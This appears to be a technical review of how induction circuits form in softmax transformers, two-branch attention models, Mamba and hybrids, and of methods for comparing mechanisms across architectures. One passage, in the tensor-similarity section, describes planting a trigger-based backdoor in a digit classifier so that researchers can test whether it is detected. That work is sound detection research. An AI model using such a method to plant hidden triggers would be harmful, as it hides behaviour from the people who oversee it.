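*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates the copying of tokens from the copying of word meanings in four open models. The method relies on tokenizers splitting many words, such as "cardinals" into "card" and "inals". If we insert a head's output into an unrelated context and it raises the probability of "card", the head carries at least the next token. If the output also raises the probability of "inals" as the token after that, the head probably carries the whole word. The study calls heads that carry whole words concept induction heads, and those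 that copy individual tokens token induction heads.

In Llama-2-7b, ablating token induction heads damaged the copying of nonsense strings much faster than it damaged tasks that depend on meaning. Ablating concept induction heads quickly damaged translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms but left nonsense copying intact. Ablating either group alone had little effect on copying English words, because the other group could still do it.

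With its top 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a passage it had previously copied word for word. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. In another experiment, the study inserted the outputs of concept induction heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation of "niño" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. The model produced the Chinese word for "child".

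An ablation on ordinary English could suggest that a deep model doesn't need its token induction heads, even though a test on random tokens would show that it does. Llama-2-7b has SwiGLU layers, so the result is direct evidence that token induction heads can be important in a model with such layers. But the study doesn't compare the same architecture at several depths, so we can't tell from it how many layers a model needs before the two routes separate.

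### When heads take over from one another

The Pythia experiments suggest that copying can shift between heads during training in larger models. The 14-million-parameter model has 6 layers with 4 heads each, and the 160-million-parameter model has 12 layers with 12 heads each. After the changes to the training data, induction scores in the smaller model changed by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the larger model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger.

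Chen and colleagues interpret this as other heads compensating for the weakened one, but they present it as a preliminary observation. The observation came from changing the training data, so it doesn't show that other heads would compensate immediately if someone ablated a head in the trained model. The two models also differ in width and number of heads, so depth may not be the cause.

Other results support the idea that the mechanism isn't tied to one head. Samples that Chen and colleagues selected for one induction head in the smallest model also affected its other induction heads, while their estimated influence on most of the remaining heads was about a tenth as large. When they excluded the samples, induction developed more slowly but eventually reached a similar strength.

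The heads Chen and colleagues targeted also show that a layer number means little by itself. In all four models, the strongest previous-token head they targeted was in the layer just before the targeted induction head. Counting layers from zero, these were layers 2 and 3 in the smallest model, and layers 4 and 5 in the largest, which had six more layers after them. This evidence is only suggestive, because they didn't test whether the paired heads were connected.

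### A built-in copy head

The carrier of copying can also shift because the architecture includes a component for it. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a copy head to the output of transformers. It compares the final residual stream at the current position with those at earlier positions, gives each position a softmax weight $\alpha_t(\tau)$, and assigns that weight to the token there. The model mixes the result with its ordinary prediction:

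$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t\sum_{\tau\,:\,x_\tau=v}\alpha_t(\tau)$$

The gate $\lambda_t$ determines how much the model relies on the copy head. It depends on the probability of a special copy token and on an attention sink, which lets the model use its ordinary prediction when nothing in the context is worth copying.

Godey and Artzi trained models of 1.7 billion parameters with and without the copy head, using the same settings. They tested the models on sequences of random tokens repeated once, and counted a head as an induction head if its average attention to the correct target exceeded 0.3. On inputs of 128 tokens, models with the copy head had 4 induction heads, while those without it had 13 to 15.

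Yet the models with the copy head copied better. The model with ordinary full attention had a loss of 13.8 on the repeated half of a 2,048-token input, worse than the 10.8 from uniform guessing, even though the input was within the training length. The corresponding model with a copy head predicted that half almost perfectly. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies.

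Godey and Artzi conclude that the copy head takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. That is plausible, but the copy head also affects how the rest of the model learns. When they stopped its gradients from reaching the other layers, most of the overall performance gain disappeared. The number of heads counted also depends on the score threshold, since ten heads that each scored 0.25 would all be left out.

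We should expect the copy head to replace induction heads but not previous-token heads, though the published count doesn't test this. To copy B, the copy head has to point to B's position, and its key there comes from the residual stream at that position. Some earlier component must therefore have added the identity of A, the preceding token, to that stream.

### Comparing depth and architecture separately

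A comparison between a two-layer two-branch model and Llama-2-7b would change both depth and attention, so either could explain a difference in how the models copy. For example, if ablating one head destroyed copying in the two-branch model but had almost no effect in Llama, the cause could be two-branch attention concentrating induction in a single head. But a two-layer softmax model could show the same concentration because it has fewer heads. Likewise, if the two-branch model had no concept induction heads, the cause could be its size.

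To isolate the effect of attention, we need softmax and two-branch models with the same depth, width, number of heads and training data. We also need to test more than one depth, since a difference between two-layer models may disappear at twelve layers. Even within one architecture, width and number of heads can change along with depth. The small models of Olsson and colleagues all have a width of 768 and 12 heads per layer, so only their depth varies, but their full-scale models grow wider as they get deeper, and the total number of heads rises from 32 to 1,600.

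For induction, the number of steps that move information between positions is a better basis for comparing models than the number of layers. A one-layer model with mixed keys and an ordinary two-layer model both have two such steps.

### What depth predicts for two-branch models

A two-branch model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers can't perform induction, however many heads it has. Consider four strings that all end in A:

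| String | Token that induction should predict |
|---|---|
| A B C D A | B |
| C D A B A | B |
| A D C B A | D |
| C B A D A | D |

As in the earlier four-string task, each position contributes separately to the difference between the logits of B and D. The top two strings together contain the same tokens at the same positions as the bottom two, so the logit differences of each pair must have the same sum. But induction requires a positive sum for the top pair and a negative sum for the bottom pair. The brute-force softmax solution avoids this conflict because raising one position's attention weight lowers the others'.

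A feed-forward layer after the attention layer could also get around the limit by combining the tokens that separate heads bring in from two neighbouring positions. But this would again require heads for every distance, so we shouldn't expect a one-layer model to learn general induction this way.

With mixed keys, one two-branch layer should be enough. If each key contains 10% of its own position's key and 90% of the previous one, the two branches give the correct position a weight of $0.9^2=0.81$ and a position that holds A a weight of $0.1^2=0.01$. With a 40:60 mixture, these weights are 0.36 and 0.16, and scaling up the scores doesn't help. The head could learn a better mixture or subtract a constant of 0.4 from one branch. With the subtraction, the correct position gets $0.6\times0.2=0.12$, while positions that hold A get $0.4\times0=0$ and unrelated positions get $0\times(-0.4)=0$.

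Training a one-layer two-branch model with mixed keys would test whether it can learn the matching step without softmax, since the architecture already provides the previous-token step. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because poor optimisation could also cause it.

In an ordinary two-branch model with at least two layers, we should expect the previous-token step to come before the matching step, as it does with softmax. But the previous-token step may involve more heads. A two-branch head can't remove unwanted attention to tokens at other distances by scaling up its scores, but several heads can write to the same subspace and cancel one another's errors. If one head writes the previous token with weight 1 and another token with weight 0.2, a second head can write that other token with weight −0.2. Removing the second head would then damage copying even though it never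 attends to the previous token.

Deeper two-branch models should also develop overlapping copying heads, since a model can have spare heads and benefit from copying both words and meanings without softmax. Depth makes these heads harder to study algebraically. Without normalisation or feed-forward layers, each two-branch layer multiplies the degree of the model's polynomial by five, so two layers give degree 25 and 18 layers give degree 3.8 trillion. The basic induction path alone has degree 13: two queries and one value of degree 1 each, plus two keys of degree 5 each, which pass through the previous-token head. Tracing that path is therefore more practical than expanding a deep model in full, but it requires finding the right heads first.

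## Do induction circuits appear in state space models and hybrids?

Induction appears in some state space models, which have no softmax attention. In Mamba, the one researchers have studied most closely, a short convolution replaces the previous-token head, and the model usually stores the token pair one position later than a transformer does. In hybrids with softmax layers, most of the copying seems to happen in those layers.

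### How a state space model carries information

A softmax model keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. A state space model keeps only a fixed-size list of numbers, the state, and updates it at every token. Mamba runs many small states in parallel, one for each channel of a layer. For a channel with input $x_t$, and leaving out a direct path from input to output, the rule is

$$h_t = e^{-\Delta_t r}\odot h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t\cdot h_t$$

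The vectors $b_t$ and $c_t$ and the positive number $\Delta_t$ all depend on the input at position $t$, while $r$ is a list of learned decay rates. A token with $\Delta_t$ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. When $\Delta_t$ is large, the token writes strongly but also erases more of the existing state.

Expanding the recurrence gives the weight with which position $s$ contributes to the output at position $t$:

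$$w_{ts} = \Delta_s \sum_n c_{t,n}\, b_{s,n}\, e^{-r_n(\Delta_{s+1}+\dots+\Delta_t)}$$

So $c_t$ acts as a query, $b_s$ as a key and $x_s$ as a value. As in two-branch attention, the weight can be negative and is not divided by a sum.

Exact copying is harder for a state space model because its state has a fixed size, while the amount to store grows with the input. A softmax model adds storage for each token. A string of 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 contains 16,000 bits of information. Keys in the state also interfere with one another. If each state has 16 entries, two random unit-length keys overlap by about 0.25, compared with 0.09 for keys with 128 entries. Stored content also decays. With $r=1$ and $\Delta=0.01$ at every token, a state entry keeps 37% of its content after 100 tokens and less than 0.01% after 1,000.

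Mamba also has a short convolution that matters for induction. Before the input reaches the state, this convolution mixes each position with the three before it, using separate learned weights for each channel.

### Comparing Mamba with a transformer

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compares Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a softmax transformer with the same tokenizer and training text. Both have a residual stream of width 768. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, because a Mamba layer combines functions that a transformer splits between attention and feed-forward layers.

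Wang and colleagues first checked whether Pythia and Mamba represent similar things. Single neurons are hard to compare across architectures, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector from a small number of active units, called features, which often respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Each autoencoder had 24,576 features. For every Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated best with it over a million tokens.

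| Pythia's features matched against | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from a different random seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random features of similar sparsity | under 0.2 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average only slightly more than changing the seed did. The comparison somewhat favours Mamba, since its 24 layers provide twice as many candidate features as the second Pythia model does. The best matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token. Two features with the same complex theme could correlate poorly because they responded most strongly to different examples, so Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature as unique to one architecture.

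Shared features are weak evidence of a shared induction circuit. Two models trained on the same text could both have a feature for the word "in" and still use different mechanisms for copying.

### Tracing the circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study the circuit itself. They ran Mamba on a normal input, A B … A, and on a corrupted one in which another token replaced B. They then put one activation from the corrupted run into the normal run, let its effect spread only along chosen paths, and measured the change in B's logit. They did this for distances of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As, with 128 random examples in each condition. In a final test, they corrupted A instead of B.

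| Activation replaced | Change in B's logit |
|---|---|
| Layer 17's state just before the second A | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Layer 20's state just before the second A | −0.7 to −2.0 |
| Input to layer 17's state at B | about 0 |
| Input to layer 17's state at the token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution at B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution at A, with A corrupted | −8.3 to −11.4 |

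A drop of 9 in B's logit divides the odds of B by about 8,000 relative to a token whose logit doesn't change. The results suggest that the convolution in layer 17 combines A and B, the state stores the combination, and the model retrieves B from the state when it reaches the second A. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm.

The interventions support the two steps well, but the data don't establish the claim of a single algorithm. Wang and colleagues patched only Mamba and relied on earlier work for the transformer half of the comparison, and they acknowledge that they haven't measured the similarity quantitatively. Their tables give changes in the logit but not its original value, so we can't tell how much of the prediction the circuit accounts for. They also treat layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant, but at distances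 of 64 and 128 tokens, replacing layer 12's state lowered the logit by about 2, more than replacing layer 20's did. Layer 12 may help with copying over longer distances.

### One position late

In a transformer given A B C A, the previous-token head writes A's identity at position 2, where B is. Mamba instead writes the combination of A and B into its state at position 3, where C is. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. The convolution at position 2 already covers both A and B, so Mamba could have stored the pair there, but replacing the state's input at position 2 changed the logit by no more than 0.01.

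*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had found the same shift in a different task, in which a 370-million-parameter Mamba model completes a sentence with the right name. If Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, the model should predict "Lucas". The names seemed to enter the state of layer 39 one token late. To find out whether an earlier layer had moved them, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso separately patched each of the four offsets in layer 39's convolution. The effect came mainly from the offset that reads the preceding token, so this convolution caused the delay.

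Neither study explains the delay in Mamba, but it affects measurement. A version of the prefix-matching score that used only the weight on B would miss the circuit in Mamba-130M, even though the model's prediction depends heavily on that circuit.

### Short convolutions in place of previous-token heads

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on associative recall. The input lists key-value pairs and then repeats one key, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. Their inputs had 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192.

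To locate the mechanism, the researchers corrupted the relevant key where it first appeared and then, just before the second layer, restored the original vector at one position. If the prediction recovers when the vector is restored at the value, the first layer has moved the key's identity there, as a previous-token head would. If it recovers when the vector is restored at the repeated key (the query), the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table shows the probability of the correct answer, in percent, for models of width 256. Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and the last three models are other alternatives to softmax attention.

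| Model | Normal | Key corrupted | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

When Arora and colleagues intervened inside Mamba's layers, they found the two steps of induction. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution moved the key's identity to the next key, which is the token after the value. The state then handled the retrieval. This is the same off-by-one placement as before, but in models trained from scratch on an artificial task. Tests between layers had suggested that Mamba didn't use induction, because they showed a single layer going straight from the input to the answer.

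Changing the width of the convolution confirmed its role. Mamba failed when the convolution was missing or covered only the current token, and accuracy jumped once it covered two tokens. Mamba therefore needs access to the preceding token, as the one-layer softmax model with mixed keys did. The result also suggests that the off-by-one placement is optional. A two-token convolution at the next key covers only that key and the value before it, so a model that solves the task in one layer with this width presumably joins each key to its value at the value's position.

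A second task, Associative Treecall, does not require adjacent pairs. A random grammar generates strings in which a variable number of tokens can separate a key from its value, so a convolution with fixed offsets is less useful. Mamba learned this task without convolutions, reaching 93.4% at width 256. Restoring the vector at the value now repaired most of the damage, so the first layer's state moved the key's identity to the value and the second layer's state retrieved it. Both steps of the circuit therefore worked without softmax or a convolution. The task is easier in one respect, since its vocabulary had only 20 symbols and the grammar made some answers more predictable.

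### Gather and aggregate heads in larger models

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) looks for a related mechanism in pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a multiple-choice question, a gather head collects the contents of each answer option at the option's last token, usually a line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the last token of the correct option and retrieves the option's letter.

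The gather-and-aggregate mechanism has the same two steps as induction but is a different circuit. A gather head summarises a whole segment, while a previous-token head copies a single token. The aggregate head then selects information based on the question, which doesn't require a repeated token.

Bick and colleagues removed the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a softmax transformer, and kept only one gather head and one aggregate head in the last two remaining layers. The model still scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Without either head, it scored about 25%, the same as guessing. The full model had other ways to find the answer when it had to look up a word in a list of 20 word–number pairs, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

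They found the same division of work in two state space models, Llamba-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B. To test this, they kept only the suspected heads in the final two layers of the shortened models and blocked every connection that the hypothesis didn't require. They report that accuracy didn't drop. Falcon-Mamba is the stronger evidence, because Llamba was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B and its heads appear in the same layers as Llama's.

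The heads were less precise in the state space models, where gather heads picked up tokens from outside their segment and aggregate heads also attended to tokens next to the right one. The shortened Llama needed one aggregate head to keep 98% of its MMLU score, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%. Removing 20 retrieval heads from the full models lowered Llama's score from 68.1% to 38.1% but Llamba's only from 60.7% to 59.0%. Bick and colleagues attribute this to many weaker heads doing overlapping work, so ablating a few heads could easily fail to reveal the mechanism in a state space model.

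They also say that their results conflict with those of Arora and colleagues, who found retrieval within a single Mamba layer. They attribute the difference to small models and artificial tasks. Part of the difference may also come from the length of what the model has to collect. Mamba's convolution covers four tokens, enough to join a key to an adjacent value but too few for many answer options. An earlier layer has to gather longer segments, as in Treecall.

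### Where hybrids do their copying

Hybrids combine state space layers with a smaller number of attention layers. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), the paper that introduced Mamba-2, hypothesizes that the attention layers look up earlier tokens directly, so the model doesn't have to compress the whole context into its state. Adding six attention layers to a 350-million-parameter Mamba-2 model noticeably improved perplexity, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't show which layers do the copying.

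Ablations show that a hybrid's MMLU score can depend heavily on a few attention heads. Bick and colleagues disabled aggregation in nine attention heads of the hybrid Zamba2-7B and left its state space layers unchanged. Its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its score on tasks that mainly test knowledge stayed at about 70%. They also built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to imitate the corresponding Llama layer, and it scored 33% on MMLU. Restoring Llama's attention in layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and restoring a single head raised it to 44%. Restoring attention in most other layers made little difference or reduced the score.

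In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed the output of every attention head in three hybrids (RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6). None could then find a fact hidden in a long text, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. But Jamba also lost about 42 points on MMLU, and removing attention changes the input to every later layer, so the state space layers might contribute to retrieval in ways that this test can't detect.

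In another experiment, they set RecurrentGemma-2B's attention weights to zero on everything except the hidden fact while the model generated its answer. Retrieval rose from 50.3% to 85.7%, although the remaining weights no longer summed to one. Giving all the fact's tokens the same average weight instead reduced retrieval to 3.7%. So a model trained with softmax could retrieve with weights that didn't sum to one, as long as their relative sizes were preserved.

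Some hybrids have this division of work by design. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid whose designers kept the attention heads that mattered most for retrieval in the original transformer. It reports that 11 of the hybrid's 20 attention heads were crucial for looking up values, compared with 5 of its 492 state space heads. *HydraHead* (2026) also uses causal tests on a pretrained model to guide the design of a hybrid. Zamba2 is better evidence of where copying develops during training when designers don't assign it in advance.

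### Does this carry over to two-branch attention?

The behaviour and the order of the two steps recurred in the models that copied well, but the components and positions varied:

| Model | What joins A and B | Where | What retrieves B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | previous-token head | at B | induction head in a later layer |
| Based | short convolution | at B | linear attention in a later layer |
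| Mamba-130M | short convolution | after B | state in the same layer |
| Mamba without convolutions, on Treecall | first layer's state | at the value | second layer's state |

The architecture of state space models gives some reason to expect the two steps to recur. When the second A arrives, the model has only its states and the last few tokens to work with. To copy B over a long distance, any such model must therefore have already linked A to B in its states.

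Mamba is still useful evidence about two-branch attention because its matching step also lacks softmax. Trained on ordinary text, Mamba-130M learned to find a match using weights that can be negative and don't sum to one. This makes it more plausible that a two-branch language model can learn the matching step too.

It is less certain whether the previous-token step transfers. Mamba's convolution gives it direct access to the preceding token, whereas a two-branch transformer has to learn an attention head for this. Without convolutions, Mamba failed at associative recall but learned Treecall, so its results are mixed.

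An induction circuit that survives the move from attention to a recurrent state may not survive the move from softmax to two-branch attention. The second move seems smaller, but we may not be able to rank architectures by their distance from a softmax transformer. Mamba stores context less like a softmax transformer than two-branch attention does, but its convolution makes the first step of induction easier than in either kind of transformer. Some changes of architecture, such as those in H3 and Hyena, can also prevent good recall altogether, at least at the sizes that Arora and colleagues tested.

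Hybrids are even weaker evidence about a model made only of two-branch layers, because that model has no softmax heads to do the copying. They show which layers end up copying when more than one kind is available. If a model that mixed two-branch and softmax layers copied well, that would not show that the two-branch heads could do it.

Researchers also risk finding the circuit they already have in mind. Wang and colleagues chose their corruptions to fit the known induction circuit, and Bick and colleagues restricted heads to the connections that their hypothesis predicted. But neither expected the off-by-one placement, which suggests that these methods can still reveal something new. Researchers can also miss a circuit because they expect it elsewhere. The first tests by Arora and colleagues covered only the key, the value and the query, but Mamba usually joined the key and value at the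 next key.

A two-branch transformer could do something similar. In the sequence A B C A, first-layer heads could copy both A and B to C's position, and the induction head could then attend to that position and retrieve B. Measuring only the contribution from B's own position would miss this head, so a search for induction in two-branch models should also patch the positions after B.

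## When do two architectures share a mechanism?

Two architectures can share a mechanism under a broad description and differ under a more detailed one. A softmax head and a two-branch head can both find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it, but only the softmax head divides a fixed amount of attention among the candidates. Whether induction transfers therefore depends partly on how closely we require the two mechanisms to match.

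### From the same behaviour to the same function

Two models can match in at least five ways, and each needs its own evidence.

| What both models share | Evidence | How they could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: A B … A leads to B | predictions on repeated random tokens | one compares tokens, the other shifts a stored position |
| Roles: a previous-token head and a head that matches and copies | what each head attends to and writes | the two heads may be connected in only one model |
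| Causal path: the previous-token head supplies the matching head's keys | interventions on that connection | one averages its matches, the other adds them up |
| Algorithm: the same rule for matching, combining and copying | interventions on every intermediate step | one copies more strongly or lets through more background |
| Function: proportional outputs on every input | the weights | one may use a single unit where the other uses two |

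We can distinguish the usual circuit from the position-based one in *Induction heads—illustrated* by intervening on the model, but not by observing its behaviour. Replacing the previous-token head's output with its output on an unrelated text would break the usual circuit but not the position-based one.

Finding the right heads isn't enough to show a shared mechanism either. A model could have a previous-token head that serves some other purpose, while its induction head gets its information about the preceding token from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The patching experiments on Mamba-130M are valuable because they tested the connection between components.

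Two models with the same causal path can still combine matches differently, since a softmax head averages them and a two-branch head adds them. The usual test rarely reveals this difference because it repeats a random sequence only once. Almost every token then has a single earlier match, and averaging one match gives the same result as adding it.

Even proportional outputs on every input don't guarantee that two models use the same algorithm. A bilinear layer can compute $x^2-y^2$ with two hidden units, one for each square, or with a single unit that multiplies $x+y$ by $x-y$. The two layers agree on every input, but removing a unit from the first leaves one of the squares, while removing the only unit from the second leaves an output of zero.

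Softmax and two-branch attention also cannot meet this standard. A softmax weight lies between 0 and 1, whereas a non-constant polynomial is unbounded. Two heads whose weights depend on the input can therefore agree on all the text we test, but not on every possible input vector.

### Tensor similarity

For polynomial networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed a way to compare functions from the weights alone. Their measure, tensor similarity, is a cosine between two whole networks. If $f$ and $g$ are the functions that the networks compute, it is

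$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. For polynomials, one can work out these averages exactly from the coefficients, without running the networks on any data.

For example, the similarity between $x^2-y^2$ and $x^2$ is $2/\sqrt{12}\approx0.58$. The average of $x^4$ is 3 and the average of $x^2y^2$ is 1, so the numerator is $3-1=2$, and the squared lengths are 4 and 3. The similarity between $x^2-y^2$ and $(x+y)(x-y)$ is 1.

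A value of 1 means that one function is a positive multiple of the other on every input. Two language models could still assign different probabilities, since doubling all the logits squares the odds between any two tokens.

The guarantee is weaker in the other direction for deep networks, where a low similarity can reflect a different grouping of steps instead of a different function. Treating a whole network as one tensor would be intractable, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues process it layer by layer. Suppose that one two-layer network computes $wxyz$ as $(wx)(yz)$ and another computes it as $(wy)(xz)$. Their outputs are always equal, but the layer-by-layer calculation for bilinear layers returns a similarity of 0 because the first layers have no products in common.

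Tensor similarity's main advantage over comparing outputs is that it doesn't depend on which inputs are tested. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues demonstrated this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's answer only when a trigger is present. They trained a network with one bilinear layer to read digits in photographs of house numbers. They then stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the images, changed the labels of those images to 9, and continued training. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%.

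To test how clearly each measure detected the change, they took the average similarity between checkpoints from the same phase (before or after the backdoor) and subtracted the average for checkpoints from different phases.

| Measure | Gap between phases |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" alone | 0.43 |
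| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on the stamped images worked best, but an investigator would need to know the trigger to do this. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 0.43 also depends on knowing which digit to examine. Without that kind of knowledge, tensor similarity did only modestly better than a plain comparison of weights.

Tensor similarity's lead over the plain weight comparison was larger when they trained a network on the digits in stages. After they removed 9 from the training data, the network forgot it, and tensor similarity grouped the resulting network with checkpoints from before it had learned 9. The plain weight comparison showed this grouping much less clearly. In another experiment, a network learned addition modulo 113, and tensor similarity showed that its function kept changing after its accuracy on unseen sums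 had become perfect.

The experiment closest to induction used the two-layer, two-branch model trained on The Pile, a large collection of text. It compared 101 checkpoints from a single run of about 4 billion tokens. Tensor similarity divided training into several stages with sharp transitions, while other measures, including the similarity of outputs on text from The Pile, mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

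Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues didn't investigate what changed at each of those transitions. Induction heads form abruptly in softmax models, which is a reason to look for them there. But the model's predictions of common token sequences also improved through most of training, so the stages could have nothing to do with induction.

Gaussian inputs also differ from text. A token has one nonzero vocabulary entry, whereas a Gaussian input has a random positive or negative value in every entry. In a small test with nine input distributions, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of them. The correlation fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always −10, making many weights irrelevant to the answer. A language model that sees only real tokens could have irrelevant weights too.

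A commenter on Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' announcement worried that, in a language model, random strings would account for much of the measured difference. The researchers consider this desirable and note that one could weight the measure towards a chosen dataset. Induction has to work on random strings, so the objection matters less here than it would for grammar. A larger problem is that a score for the whole network mixes induction with everything else the model does. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest comparing individual paths through a network next, which could isolate the path from a previous-token head to an induction head.

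Tensor similarity can compare two-branch models with each other but not with softmax attention models, because it requires both networks to be polynomials. This requirement also excludes SwiGLU. The first terms of a power series could replace the exponential in softmax, but for a score of 6 the series needs terms up to the tenth power to come within 5% of the right value. Softmax also divides by a sum, which no polynomial can reproduce exactly.

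### Interpretive equivalence

A test that uses only hidden vectors can, at least in principle, compare models with different architectures. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm for a task without first identifying that algorithm. They call a simplified causal description of a model an interpretation, and a network that fits it an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

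In practice, Sun and Toneva sample implementations. They find components that don't affect a model's output on the task and alter them, which gives variants that should still run the same algorithm. They then take two variants of one model and a variant of the other, and check whether the two from the same model resemble each other more than they resemble the outsider. Resemblance means how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden vectors into the other's, in both directions. They repeat the comparison with the models' roles swapped. After $n$ rounds of two comparisons, the score, called congruity, is

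$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

where $s$ is the number of comparisons in which the variants from the same model were closer. If they are always closer, $s=2n$ and congruity is 0. If they are closer only half of the time, $s=n$ and congruity is 1.

Congruity can be 1 even when the two models' variants are easy to tell apart. This happens when one model's variants differ widely, while the other's are nearly identical and sit in the middle of that spread. Two variants of the first model are then never closer to each other than to variants of the second, while two variants of the second are always closer to each other than to variants of the first. This could matter across architectures if altering unimportant components disturbs one architecture much more than the other. Reporting the count for each model separately would expose the problem.

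Sun and Toneva tested the method on a task with known answers, detecting whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 transformers for each, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. Congruity was high between transformers that shared an algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

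Sun and Toneva then compared pretrained models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva couldn't establish why. The families also differ in their training text, which might lower congruity even between models with the same algorithm.

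All of these networks are transformers with standard attention. The definitions don't require softmax, but the mathematical guarantees have conditions. Sun and Toneva prove that similar hidden vectors imply similar interpretations, and the reverse, when three conditions hold: the models give similar outputs, their hidden vectors relate almost linearly to those outputs, and small changes to a circuit cause small changes in its hidden vectors. The guarantee that similar hidden vectors imply similar interpretations is weak if the interpretation is so vague that very different networks implement it. This guarantee also requires that some network with the first model's architecture can implement the second model's interpretation.

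That last condition matters for softmax and two-branch attention. A two-branch circuit can implement "find a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copy it", but it cannot exactly implement "average over all such tokens", because averaging requires division. Whether the theorem applies would depend on how detailed the interpretation is, but the test was meant to work without specifying that level of detail.

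The choice of inputs could also decide the result. A linear map can undo a change of sign or scale, so the two kinds of head might look alike if every input contains one match. But if some inputs contain one match and others ten, the two-branch head's output is ten times larger on the inputs with ten matches, while the softmax head's output hardly changes. No linear map can then convert one output into the other.

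Even when two models have very similar hidden vectors, their behaviour should be compared separately. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* reports that small transformers with similar hidden vectors don't always make similar predictions, and that the result depends on which hidden vectors are compared.

### Can several mechanisms fit one network?

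Asking whether two networks share an algorithm assumes that each has one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They found 85 circuits within that network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 535.8 different ways. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithms' steps did. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

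When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. A language model performs many tasks but is also vastly larger, so these two trends don't clearly predict how many explanations it would have.

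Two models could appear to share an induction mechanism because researchers tried the same explanation on both. Suppose that a softmax head needs two matching tokens and a two-branch head needs only one. Repeated random strings rarely reveal the difference, so someone who used such strings to test the one-token description on both heads would wrongly conclude that the mechanism had transferred.

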